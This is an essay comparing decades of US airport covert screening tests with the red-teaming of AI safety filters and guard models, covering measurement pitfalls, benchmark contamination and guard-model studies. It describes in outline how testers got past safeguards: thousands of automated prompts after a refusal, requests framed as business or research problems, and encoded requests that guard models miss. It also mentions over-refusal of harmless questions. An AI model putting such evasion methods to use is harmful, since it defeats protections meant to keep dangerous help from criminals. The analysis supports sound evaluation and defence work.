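# What decades of covert airport screening tests teach about red-teaming AI safety filters

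## How covert checkpoint tests and AI filter tests work

In a covert test of airport security, a disguised tester tries to get a forbidden item past screeners who don't know about the test. US officials have run such tests since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw airport screening until 2001, when Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to take over. Screeners have often done badly, most famously in 2015, when they failed 67 of 70 tests by the Inspector General of the TSA's parent department.

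Companies that build AI systems now run similar tests. A chatbot that can explain chemistry or write software can also help somebody make a poison or break into a network, so developers give it a safety filter. The filter includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. It often also includes classifiers, which are separate models that block requests or answers they flag as harmful. Developers and governments test the filter with a red team, a group of people who attack it as an adversary would. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to give help it should refuse.

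Critics often call checkpoint measures "security theater" when they reassure travellers without protecting them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether the term also fits AI red-teaming. They reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises, most of them run by AI companies. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was or what it should cover, and no standard for reporting it. Testers found risky behaviour in all six exercises, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether developers had fixed the problems. Still, each red team also caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues objected to how much weight companies and regulators put on red-teaming, and wrote that treating it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

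Airport testing can help with that question because its record is much longer. Checkpoint testing has gone through several rounds of embarrassment and reform, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has documented much of this history. Comparing airport and AI cases should show how each institution measured failure, what it did with the result, and whether the defence then improved against real adversaries or only against familiar tests. The comparison can show which testing habits have misled people before, though it cannot prove that AI filters will follow the same course as checkpoints.

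### One test at a checkpoint

GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) describes how a covert test runs, based on 26 that GAO auditors watched. A written scenario first sets out the test's purpose, the forbidden item and whether it will go on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. The item is a dummy weapon or bomb built for the test. When the TSA's Inspection office runs the test, specialists at headquarters build every dummy and hide it the same way each time, and the testers learn a background story that explains their trip. Tests by local airport staff were less uniform because about 80 teams assembled their own dummies, partly from a standard kit and partly from things they bought. TSA officials admitted that such differences could make an item easier or harder to find.

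Before testing begins, managers tell the local police and the Federal Security Director, the senior TSA official at the airport, about the test. Inspection tells them only moments before its first tester walks in. The tester, carrying the test object, then queues like any other passenger. A document checker compares the tester's boarding pass and identification. The bag goes through an X-ray machine, and the tester goes through a metal detector or body scanner. If any of these checks picks up something odd, screeners may pat the tester down or swab for traces of explosive. The TSA counts a detection if screeners recognise the object and keep it out of the area beyond the checkpoint, and a miss otherwise. The miss rate is the share of test objects that get through.

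After a test, the testers meet with the screeners and their supervisors, review the correct procedure for anything that went wrong, and record which task failed and why. GAO found that the recorded reasons were not very reliable. Testers had to choose between a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill and a failure to give the step enough importance, and the headquarters testers GAO observed all said they chose one particular reason by default after ruling out the other two. US law bars anyone who fails a covert test from performing that screening function until they complete remedial training.

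### One test of an AI filter

AI developers have no common procedure of this kind. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, opens with the complaint that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. However, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a good worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which follows a hypothetical developer through a full test. Three of the six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

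An AI filter test begins with a list of forbidden requests, which serves the same purpose as the scenario in an airport test. Experts on the relevant danger write the list to cover the likely routes to harm. Lists vary considerably in breadth. For its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote queries that showed clear intent to commit a range of crimes and translated them into several languages, for a total of thousands of queries.

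The attackers then work with a stated level of access and a time limit. In Clymer and colleagues' example, they may be employees, contractors or outsiders, and the developer gives them at least the means it expects a novice criminal to have, where a novice is someone with little expertise and less than $30,000. They can attempt the requests in any order and type whatever they like. Real testers sometimes get more access than a criminal would. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let red teams from AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) see its classifiers' scores so they could refine their attacks.

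A request meets the filter in layers, much as a bag does. An input classifier reads it and may reject it. If the request gets past, the model may refuse, because its training taught it to. If the model answers, an output classifier reads request and answer together and may block the answer before the user sees it. (Anthropic's constitutional classifiers follow a similar plan.)

An answer that gets past an AI filter still has to be graded, because it may be vague, wrong or of no use to a criminal. Checkpoint testers don't have this problem, since they packed the dummy bomb themselves. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without its filter. xAI used another model to grade the answers.

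Graders make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what the mistakes do to the score. Let α be the true rate at which attacks succeed. If the grader recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures, the measured rate will on average be

Tα + F(1 − α).

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. The grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly but errs in different directions, so the measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. Grader error distorts results more when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the grader recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of everything else, the measured rate is nearly 6%, and most of that is grader error.

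For each attacker, the test in Clymer and colleagues' example produces a curve that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled. After a bad result, only the company's own commitment obliges it to repair the filter, or at worst restrict access to the model, before the risk passes a limit the company set. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends regular reassessment and a role for outside parties. Neither document is legally binding, unlike the statute that requires screeners who fail a test to be taken off the job.

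### Measuring and searching

People run these tests either to measure how well staff, or a model, follow existing rules or to find weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet. When GAO audited the TSA in 2019, the agency had an office for each purpose. Security Operations tested only whether screeners followed standard procedure, while Inspection could test anything, including the machines and the procedures themselves. The distinction matters because a screener can follow every rule and still miss a bomb that the rules did not foresee. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates benchmark evaluations from red-teaming, which attacks existing safeguards and explores new risks.

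Usually, only measurement can produce a failure rate for a whole system. To say that screeners miss a given share of bombs, a tester has to define which attempts the figure covers and then sample them fairly. This is easier when testing against existing rules, because the tester can sample from existing checkpoints and procedures. In a search, the tester follows hunches, drops what fails and spends more time on what works. A single working jailbreak proves that a hole exists (Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof"). But if a red team gets through with three ideas out of five, that doesn't show that the filter fails 60% of the time, because the team chose those five ideas for looking promising.

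Random sampling lets a testing office estimate a detection rate even when its purpose is to find weaknesses. Inspection has picked its airports at random since 2016, so it can state a detection rate for a scenario across the airports it sampled from. In fiscal year 2016 it ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain explosive devices in carry-on luggage could get through. The resulting rate applies only to those devices in that kind of luggage, because the tests didn't cover other devices or hiding places.

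A fair sample is also of little use if it comes from the wrong list. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through PreCheck lanes, where vetted travellers get lighter screening. The next year, Security Operations tested 30 scenarios, only one of which used a PreCheck lane. Published lists of AI prompts can have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten. The choice of goals can also determine how resistant a model looks to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

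### Misses and false alarms

A false alarm is a harmless bag or request that the defence stops. In AI models this is usually called over-refusal. When a defence uses a threshold, moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. A classifier, for example, scores each request for how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as chemistry homework questions, while raising it lets more of both through. A screener looking at an X-ray image has no number to adjust but faces the same trade-off. Searching every bag thoroughly could bring the miss rate close to zero, but it would also mean stopping every harmless bag. Lowering both rates at once requires a better way to tell harmful from harmless, such as a sharper X-ray machine or a better-trained classifier.

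Across an airport system, stricter screening can cause millions of needless searches. According to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), U.S. airports screened about 660 million passengers and 2 billion bags in fiscal year 2014. A false-alarm rate of 1% on the bags would mean 20 million needless searches a year, or about 55,000 a day. Raising the rate to 3% to catch a few more test objects would add 40 million a year. Overly strict chatbot filters can block ordinary questions; Feffer and colleagues mention models that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

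A drop in the miss rate does not by itself show that a defence has improved, because the defence may only have become stricter. The GovAI report recommends that developers publish false-alarm rates on harmless prompts alongside their results on attacks, which would let readers distinguish a better defence from a stricter one.

### Clean records and repeated tries

If a defence stops everything in *n* independent tests, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With a miss rate of *p*, the chance of stopping everything in all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean tests therefore support a claim of "under 3%", and a claim of "under 0.1%" requires 3,000. Had screeners caught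 all 280 of Inspection's devices (the real results are classified), the TSA could have claimed a miss rate under about 1.1% for that scenario. Even that figure would be too low if tests at the same airport met the same staff and equipment, because the tests would not be independent.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful chat requests. If a list like that held 3,000 requests and the model refused every one, the ceiling would be 0.1%. Rounding loosens it, since 14 failures in 3,000 would also print as 0.00. And the ceiling covers only requests like those on the list. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that act through software tools, the same card gives a rate of 0.30.

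A low ceiling on the miss rate is less reassuring when the attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 tries. At the same *p*, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate a 98% chance for a published attack that sampled 392 responses to each request. The 3/*n* rule follows from the same formula. If a filter has no misses in *n* tests, the tester still cannot exclude, at the usual level of confidence, a miss rate just under the ceiling. At that rate, an attacker with *n* tries would get through almost 95% of the time.

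Repeated attempts also make the most common figure in AI testing, the attack success rate, ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of forbidden goals reached at least once. An attacker who tries each of ten goals 100 times and succeeds once at each has a rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by goals. The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate the share of goals reached. For example, 100 requests can average 1% because one always works and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating them gains nothing. If each request instead has a 1% chance on every try, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries each.

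A smuggler seldom gets 100 tries, because each attempt requires a ticket and a person at the checkpoint, and failure can mean arrest and the loss of the weapon. A chatbot user who gets a refusal can try another prompt or use a program to send more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI testers, after a model refused them, sent it thousands of automated prompts and eventually got a recipe for a lethal mixture.

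An attempt to get past an AI filter takes little effort, but it can get the attacker banned. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, and checks identities so that a banned user cannot easily come back. During the test, it counts the delay a ban would cause as part of the red team's time. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that unlimited queries are unrealistic against a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can patch holes and ban users. None of this applies once a developer has published the model for download, because an attacker can then run it privately and, as Wang and colleagues point out, usually retrain it until the safeguards break.

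For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most or all of a set of forbidden requests.

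## The FAA's tests with standard objects, 1978 to 2001

In 1973, after a run of hijackings, the FAA ordered airlines to screen every passenger and carry-on bag. Most airlines hired security companies to do the work. By 2000, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000), almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than 2 million people a day. Mead (2003), in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*, testified that airlines typically gave the contract to the lowest bidder. Mead was then the inspector general of the Transportation Department, to which the FAA belongs. (A different inspector general ran the tests that embarrassed the TSA in 2015.)

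The FAA's own agents ran the tests, posing as passengers. Some carried standard test objects, such as guns, and others carried realistic simulated bombs made of fake explosive and off-the-shelf parts, which were harder to spot. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 if a screener missed a standard object, but it issued no fines for missed simulated bombs because it regarded those tests as training.

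The FAA had a legal reason to fine screening companies only for failing predictable tests. As the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) explained, a fine would be upheld only if the test followed standard criteria that the companies knew in advance. Even when the FAA's field agents used a simulated explosive, they had to put it in an uncluttered bag and turn it so that the X-ray operator could easily see it. This was fair to the companies, since it is hard to justify a fine for failing an unannounced standard. But it also meant that they knew roughly what kind of miss could lead to a fine.

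A company that wanted to avoid fines therefore had much more reason to teach its staff to recognize a gun in a tidy bag than to pay for extra hours of practice at finding bombs hidden among cables and shoes. This is an inference from the rules. Screeners did catch standard objects more often than simulated bombs, but that doesn't confirm the inference, because the standard objects were also easier to see.

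The fines may have been too small to teach the companies much. Cathal Flynn, who ran the FAA's security division from 1993 to 2000, counted 14,000 compliance tests in fiscal year 2000 (*Statement of Cathal L. Flynn*, 2004). If screeners had missed a fifth of the test objects and the FAA had imposed the maximum fine for every miss, the airlines would have owed about $31 million. Paying 18,000 full-time screeners one dollar an hour more would have cost about $37 million, and the raise might not have stopped the misses.

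### Miss rates and their causes

In 1978, screeners missed 13% of the test objects that FAA agents hid in carry-on bags. The FAA and the airline industry called this "significant and alarming". By 1987 the rate had risen to about 20%. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) covered 2,419 tests at major airports, in which screeners missed 496 objects.

Detection rates varied widely by region, from 34% of the objects in the worst to 99% in the best. The testers may have caused some of this spread. FAA officials told GAO in 2000 that agents chose which objects to carry. If agents were already doing so in 1987, a region whose agents favoured objects that were easy to detect would have looked better defended than it was.

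Records of real weapons were no substitute for tests because they didn't show how many weapons screeners missed. Screeners found 2,853 firearms in 1990 and 1,570 in 1999, but the drop could mean that fewer people carried guns or that screeners missed more of them. Some misses were discovered only by luck, when a passenger got through one checkpoint with a loaded gun and a screener found it before a connecting flight. Dillingham's GAO testimony, *Aviation Security* (2000), also mentions two cases in which simulated bombs from the tests got past a checkpoint and ended up aboard aircraft.

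From 1997 the FAA classed its test results as sensitive security information, and the public stopped seeing detection rates. Flynn's division still presented the results to airlines and, in closed sessions, to congressional committees. GAO could also see them but could publicly describe only the trend. Dillingham told senators in April 2000 that detection was not improving and in some cases was getting worse. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony given nine days after the attacks of 11 September, reported that detection rates had kept declining between 1991 and 1999 and that they dropped further as tests came closer to what a terrorist might try.

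Harder tests may account for part of the decline. If agents hide objects better each year, detection will fall even when the screeners are as good as before. But harder tests probably don't account for all of it, because screeners got worse at finding standard objects as well as simulated bombs between fiscal years 1998 and 1999.

In 1998 the FAA and another country tested each other's screeners with the same objects and procedures, and the foreign screeners' detection rate was more than twice the American one. GAO could not publish either rate or name the country, but since no detection rate can exceed 100%, the American screeners must have caught fewer than half of the objects. The last published rate, from 1987, was about 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1998 objects may have been harder and the test may have covered only one airport in each country, but the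 1998 result was still very poor.

GAO's main explanation was that screeners did not stay long enough to become good at the job. From May 1998 to April 1999, annual turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126%, so more people left during the year than there were jobs. If staffing was steady, the average screener left after about nine and a half months. In St. Louis, where turnover was 416%, the average was under three months. Another airport trained 993 screeners over about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end.

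Low pay was a large part of the problem. At many of the largest airports, some companies started screeners at $6 an hour or less, when the federal minimum wage was $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building offered $7. The work was also monotonous and required close attention to a screen on which a weapon almost never appeared. New screeners needed only 12 hours of training in the classroom and 40 on the job. FAA researchers also found that companies were hiring people without the aptitude for screening.

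A joint task force of the FAA and the industry had already blamed turnover, low pay and inadequate training in 1979, as had GAO in 1987. The five foreign countries that GAO visited had annual turnover of about 50% or less, and most of them paid and trained their screeners better. Their governments would not share detection rates, so GAO could not tell which of their practices mattered, if any, and drew only cautious conclusions. Detection rates at US airports were secret too, so outsiders could not check whether screeners in Honolulu, where turnover was only 37%, caught more than those in St. Louis.

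The FAA's remedies were late. By March 2000 it had installed computer-based training at 36 of the 79 airports it had planned to equip by the previous autumn. Some of those systems were in one company's offices, and rival companies did not want to send their staff there. GAO had called for performance standards for screening companies in 1987, and in 1996 Congress ordered the FAA to certify the companies. According to Mead, the FAA was ready to issue the final rule in the week of 10 September 2001, and the department then postponed it.

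### A rising score and falling detection

The Government Performance and Results Act requires federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress. The FAA set a goal for detecting test objects in carry-on bags and measured its progress with one rate that combined tests using standard objects and tests using simulated bombs. The combined rate rose in fiscal year 1999, and the FAA reported that it had almost met its goal.

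When GAO separated the two kinds of test, it found that detection had fallen in both. The combined rate had gone up because agents ran a larger share of their tests with the easy objects instead of the bombs.

The real rates are secret, but invented numbers show how this can happen. If screeners detect a share *s* of standard objects and a share *b* of simulated bombs, and a share *w* of all tests use standard objects, the combined rate is

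*ws* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

| Invented example | Standard objects detected | Simulated bombs detected | Tests using standard objects | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| Second year, screeners no better | 80% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Second year, screeners worse | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% |

In the second row, the score rises by 15 points although no screener has improved. The third row has the pattern that GAO found. Screeners are five points worse at both tasks, but the agency can report a ten-point gain.

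When the screeners haven't changed, the false gain equals the gap between the two detection rates multiplied by the shift in the mix, which here is 50 points times 0.3. A wider gap therefore makes the combined score easier to distort. If the FAA had made its simulated bombs more realistic and screeners had missed more of them, even a small shift towards guns would have raised the score noticeably. (The average score of an AI filter has the same weakness if the mix of easy and hard prompts changes between tests.)

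GAO's account does not suggest that anyone rigged the score. FAA security officials said they hadn't known the share of bomb tests would fall and hadn't considered how that would affect the combined rate. But they declined to change the method after GAO explained the problem. GAO recommended separate goals for standard objects and simulated bombs. The FAA agreed with the intent but said combining the results was reasonable because the Transportation Department tried to limit its number of goals. GAO replied that goals need to be meaningful even when their number is limited.

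The FAA's reply was weak because the agency could have kept a single goal and kept the mix of tests the same each year. GAO calculated that with the same proportions in both years, the combined rate would have been lower in 1999 than in 1998. Even with a fixed mix, better detection of guns could hide worse detection of bombs, which is a good reason to prefer GAO's two goals. The officials said they would probably revise their targets to allow for the delays in new equipment and training, but they had no plans to stop combining the results.

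### The FAA's red team

In 1990, the FAA also set up a red team that tested without the standard criteria. It did so after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. The team had four to eight members at a time. They hid simulated bombs in cluttered bags, as a terrorist might, and tested other defences such as the screening of checked luggage. These were the agency's most realistic tests, but the FAA held that it could not fine companies based on the findings because the team's methods went beyond the criteria that companies knew about.

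Screeners did badly in these tests throughout the red team's existence. In 1997 and 1998, the FAA's security operations staff asked the team to test checkpoints around the country to help determine whether the field offices' results were valid. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, later told the national commission on the September 11 attacks that where a field office reported that an airport detected 90% of test objects, the red team found a rate of about 10%, and at one airport about 3% (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003).

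These are Dzakovic's own figures. The two official reviews confirm that the red team found high failure rates, but neither gives percentages for the checkpoint tests. If the figures are even roughly right, most of the gap must have come from how the two groups tested, because both tested the same airports. A field office's 90% would then have been a fair measure of how well screeners found a familiar object in a tidy bag, but almost useless for predicting how they would do against someone trying to fool them.

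About a month after 11 September 2001, Dzakovic took his complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles disclosures by government whistleblowers. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the red team's findings to protect the airlines. He said they had told the team not to return to airports that did especially badly, and had begun to warn local FAA offices before tests. The Special Counsel sent the allegations to the Secretary of Transportation, who passed them to Mead's office. Mead reported in August 2002, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) sent the President its own assessment the following March.

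One dispute concerned Frankfurt, where in 1996 the red team planned 60 tests of X-ray screening of checked luggage. Screeners missed the simulated bomb in all of the first 13. The team paused to give the US airlines a chance to improve, came back a few months later, and got 18 more simulated bombs through before the FAA ended the project. By the 3/*n* rule, 31 misses in a row suggest that the true detection rate was below about 10%. Dzakovic said the FAA did nothing about the results.

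Mead's office found that the FAA had responded without telling the team. Its inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray photographs of the bags that had held the fake bombs, and officials pressed the German government to add layers of security. The FAA had expected poor results because the X-ray machines of the time produced low-quality black-and-white images, and it wanted the data to persuade Congress to pay for better equipment. It is unclear whether the training worked. The photographs could have taught screeners to recognise those particular bags without helping them much to spot fake bombs in others, and according to Dzakovic the team never went back to check.

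The dispute over advance notice is harder to settle. In August 1999 the team's manager, Leo Boivin, told members to contact the FAA's local security manager before testing the machines that scan checked luggage for explosives. Boivin said this saved money, because the team kept arriving to find machines out of service or without a trained operator. Dzakovic said detection was perfect on his first two trips with notice, then returned to its usual low level once he stopped giving notice.

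Mead's office compared all the trips and found slightly more failures after August 1999 than before. But the team's members did not follow the instruction consistently, which weakens the comparison. Dzakovic also said that the team moved to harder test objects at about the same time. If so, the harder objects could have hidden any benefit from the warnings, much as the easier ones had raised the FAA's combined score. But Dzakovic's two trips are weak evidence too, since he had also been on trips with perfect detection before the policy changed.

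The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, but reported that the FAA did very little with what it learned. FAA headquarters wrote to airlines about the red team's findings, but the field offices that supervised airports day to day usually received neither the letters nor the replies. Headquarters kept no record of whether anyone had fixed the problems. Retesting was generally not part of the red team's job, and the team had no written procedures for choosing airports or tests. When Mead's own testers took over covert testing after the attacks, they found many of the same weaknesses.

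Mead's office had got a better result from a different set of tests shortly before. In 1998 and 1999 its staff tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports without authorisation, and succeeded 68% of the time. It published a report, then tested again between December 1999 and March 2000. GAO told the Senate that the testers still got in more than 30% of the time, a marked improvement in a few months. Airport staff may simply have been more alert to a kind of test they had just read about. Even so, the government could compare results from before and after the report, which the FAA usually couldn't do with its red team's findings.

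The U.S. Office of Special Counsel accepted that nobody had proved a cover-up but criticized the FAA more harshly than Mead had, concluding that it had "grossly mismanaged" the red team and created a substantial danger to public safety. It argued that the effect on security was the same whether managers had buried the findings or merely neglected them. Dzakovic welcomed the general finding but rejected the rest, saying that Mead's investigators had left out his evidence and had not interviewed many of his witnesses. The investigators interviewed him again in March 2003 at the Special Counsel's request but did not change their conclusions.

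Flynn, whom Dzakovic had accused by name, denied suppressing anything and defended the whole programme before the September 11 commission in 2004. He said that the FAA had worked actively to find and fix weaknesses, and that by 2000 security was adequate for the low threat at the time. He argued that terrorists who wanted to beat it would have had to plan and rehearse in ways that intelligence agencies would notice. In support, he cited the thousands of inspections and tests done that year, but his totals don't include how often screeners failed.

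Admiral James Loy, the head of the TSA, answered the Special Counsel on the government's behalf. He called the old arrangement a "failed system" and promised that the TSA would track whether its own testers' recommendations led to action. The Special Counsel had also asked who would be held responsible for the mismanagement, and Loy replied that no former member of the red team would be allowed to do covert testing at the TSA. The Special Counsel objected that the investigation had faulted the managers who failed to act on the tests and had found no wrongdoing by the testers.

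## AI filters scored on fixed sets of prompts

AI's nearest equivalent to the FAA's standard test object is the fixed prompt set, a published list of harmful requests or known jailbreaks that anyone can use to score a filter. Many of these lists are short. AdvBench contains 520 harmful instructions, and JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct contain 100 each, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026). Researchers keep reusing the same few lists, so developers have many chances to learn what is on them.

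### How a set works

The people who build a set write requests or collect them from real users, then label each one harmful or harmless. To score a chatbot, a tester sends it every request and grades the answers. Early studies searched the answers for keywords, but Wang and colleagues note that newer ones tend to grade them against a written rubric.

Scoring a classifier is simpler, because it returns a verdict that the tester can check against the label. Much of this work concerns guard models, which are ready-made classifiers that companies publish for other developers to use. Studies of guard models often report a figure called F1. If *P* is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and *R* is the share of harmful prompts that the model flags, then

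F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Misses lower *R* and false alarms lower *P*, so a filter that makes neither error has an F1 of 1. But a filter can get a middling score without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If half the prompts in a set are harmful, a filter that flags every prompt has *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, for an F1 of 0.667. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report the same score in *GuardNet* for one version of their own detector on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Some sets contain only harmful prompts, so a filter can get a perfect score on them by flagging everything.

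### How test prompts get into training data

Developers train guard models on public collections of prompts, and many test sets come from the same collections. WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 87,000 training examples, most of them synthetic, and 1,725 test items labelled by people, according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026). Roblox's developers used the training queries to build their guard model and the test items to score it, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). This is normal practice, but it can inflate the score even if no test item was copied into the training data, because the two sets share a style that a filter can learn.

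In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tested classifiers on whole collections left out of their training. The 18 collections held about 105,000 prompts. Six were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could get many prompts right just by recognising where they came from. Neves and colleagues cite Fomin's finding that ordinary train-test splits inflated AUC by up to 8.4 points. AUC is a common score that measures the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

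Actual test prompts get into training data too, a problem known as contamination. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports an audit of the team's own small guard model for Russian and English. Before training, the team had tried to remove anything that closely matched its main test sets, including the public Aegis-2.0, but a later scan found that 21.3% of the Aegis test prompts still overlapped with the training data. The overlap was 27.1% for a Russian set of attacks that plant instructions to override the system's own, because the team had trained on material from the same source. The model missed only 4 of that set's 4,417 attacks, but its developers warn against treating this as an independent result.

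The scan looked for shared words, so it could not find paraphrases or translations. The English version of the attack set is a translation of the same items, yet its measured overlap was 0.07%.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect of such close imitations using reasoning and programming tests and Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they found in that data. They then trained Olmo on duplicates of half the puzzles in one reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on. Accuracy barely changed on a related test, but that was a poor comparison because Olmo scored close to chance on it anyway.

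That study did not test safety filters, but if they learn the same way, training a filter on imitations of some AdvBench prompts could raise its score on all of AdvBench and help much less with other kinds of requests.

### Young's test of ten guard models

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) checked whether high scores on public prompts carry over to new ones. It covered ten guard models built by or based on the work of Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: JailbreakBench, two collections of known jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them presented a request as part of somebody's research, business or customer-service problem. Young gave each prompt to each model once and measured the share of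 correct verdicts.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It got 91.0% of the public prompts right but 33.8% of the new ones. All nine models in Young's comparison of the two sets did worse on the new prompts, with drops ranging from 6.5 points to Qwen3Guard's 57.2. They did worst on 28 requests framed as corporate business, and the best model caught only a quarter of those.

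Size didn't help, and the smaller model beat the larger in both Google's pair and Meta's official pair. Two guard models answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Young also tried seven versions of the instructions on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point, so badly chosen instructions are unlikely to explain its fall.

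Young suggested that the models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledged that the study could not prove it.

### Other reasons for the fall

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the different mix of prompts. Young's accuracy figure counts harmful and harmless prompts together, and 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it will score far worse on a set with very few of them. The FAA's pooled score had the same problem.

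Young's totals are detailed enough to separate the two kinds of prompt, except for the ten new harmless ones. Each model could have got anywhere from none to all ten of those right, so the last two columns below give ranges.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
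| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B did badly on both sets, catching about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each, despite an apparent drop of 26 points. The smaller Granite model, which Young praised for generalising best, also hardly changed. The falls for Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model are real, and much too large to be due to chance in a sample of 145.

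The new prompts were also harder. Public sets tend to contain blunt requests for malware or a bomb, while Young's prompts put the request in a plausible setting. Young conceded that writing them for the study could have favoured attack styles that seemed likely to work.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Young's examples of adversarial prompts include a shopper who wants a late refund because a grandmother has died, and the borderline cases include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A filter that lets these through has arguably worked correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guard model's developer might label them differently, and might be right to.

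There seems to be no direct replication on newer guard models. Oblakov and colleagues came closest with a comparison of 35 guard models, including the same Qwen3Guard model. Qwen3Guard missed about 8% of 345 plainly worded harmful requests in Russian, taken from a set the team wrote and has not published, and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless requests. So it can do well on prompts its developers have never seen. This suggests that the framing and labelling of Young's prompts lowered its score more than their novelty did, although one test in another language isn't conclusive.

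Guard models do worse when attackers disguise their requests. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the testers applied three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training. Newer models have the same weakness. In *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, two of the strongest had F1 scores of about 0.35 and 0.30 at judging the final answers when attackers encoded their requests.

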